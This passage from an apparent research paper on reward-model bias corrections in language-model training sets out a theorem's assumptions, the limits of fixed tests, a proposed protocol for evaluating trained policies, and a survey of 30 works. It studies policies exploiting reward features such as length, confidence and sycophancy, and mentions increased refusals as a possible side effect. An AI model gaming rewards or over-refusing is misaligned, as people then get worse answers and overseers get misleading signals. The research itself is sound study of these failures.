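| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

These correlations don't appear in the test set, so scores on it can't reveal them. An audio engineer takes a similar risk by matching the loudness of two files without measuring the level at the listener's seat.

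In the paper's version, length and confidence are positively correlated in the second and third rows, so confidence falls after the correction, which most people would welcome. The third case still counts as substitution under the paper's definition, which includes any change in another unwanted feature, in either direction. The table here reverses the sign so that confidence rises, which is substitution in the ordinary sense. The proof works equally well with either sign.

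The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Training reaches the exact optimum of the reward minus the KL penalty.
- Rewards and features stay within finite limits.
- The features are distinct, so each can vary while the others stay the same.
- The test answers don't come from the language model that the developer is going to train.

Real training meets the first condition only roughly. The GRPO experiment used a β of 0.02, so at the exact optimum, a penalty of 8 per 100 tokens would multiply the odds of a response 100 tokens shorter by e^400, other things being equal. The trained policy's answers were only 17% shorter than without the penalty, so it was far from that optimum. The objection to fixed tests still applies, but the formula can't predict the size of the effect in a real run.

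The last condition matters more in practice. If the test answers come from the starting model and the developer knows β, the developer can estimate what the trained policy will write by weighting each answer by exp(R/β). The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely produces.

The theorem also shows only that a fixed test can fail, not that it usually does. In experiments by Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of the answers they selected, and 0.61 with the results of PPO training. A fixed test is therefore useful for discarding bad reward models, but not for showing that a correction removed a bias without creating another problem.

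### Testing the answers that training produces

The proposed remedy is to test the answers that each reward leads to. A developer would:

1. Optimise the same language model against the original reward and against the corrected one, either in a short training run or by choosing the best of many responses.
2. Compare the two sets of answers on an independent measure of quality, and on at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
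3. Repeat the comparison with a second language model from a different family.
4. Report how widely the rewards vary before and after the correction.

The last step is there because a correction can rescale all the rewards, which acts like changing β. If the correction halved every reward, the policy would stay closer to its starting point, and its answers might get shorter for that reason alone.

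According to a second theorem, the first two steps are enough to classify the outcome. This is close to true by definition, since the classes are defined by changes in quality and in the other features. Those changes are difficult to measure. If developers had a reliable measure of true quality, they would need a reward model much less. An LLM judge may share the biases that they are trying to remove. Developers also cannot track every feature. Even if length, confidence and sycophancy all pass, the policy may have become more likely to refuse requests or to overuse bold text.

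None of the 30 surveyed works reported enough to establish success by this standard. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two the evidence comes from the researchers' own tests of calibration and of Fein and colleagues' method. Another twelve found that quality improved but did not report enough about other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen did not isolate or measure the correction's effect on the quality of the policy's answers.

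These counts reflect how little anyone has checked, not how often corrections fail. Several of the twelve probably did improve their models, and a developer may reasonably accept a small rise in confidence for much better answers. A length penalty tends to discourage hedging, but none of the surveyed works measured the confidence of the trained policy's answers. Measuring it would be the easiest improvement.
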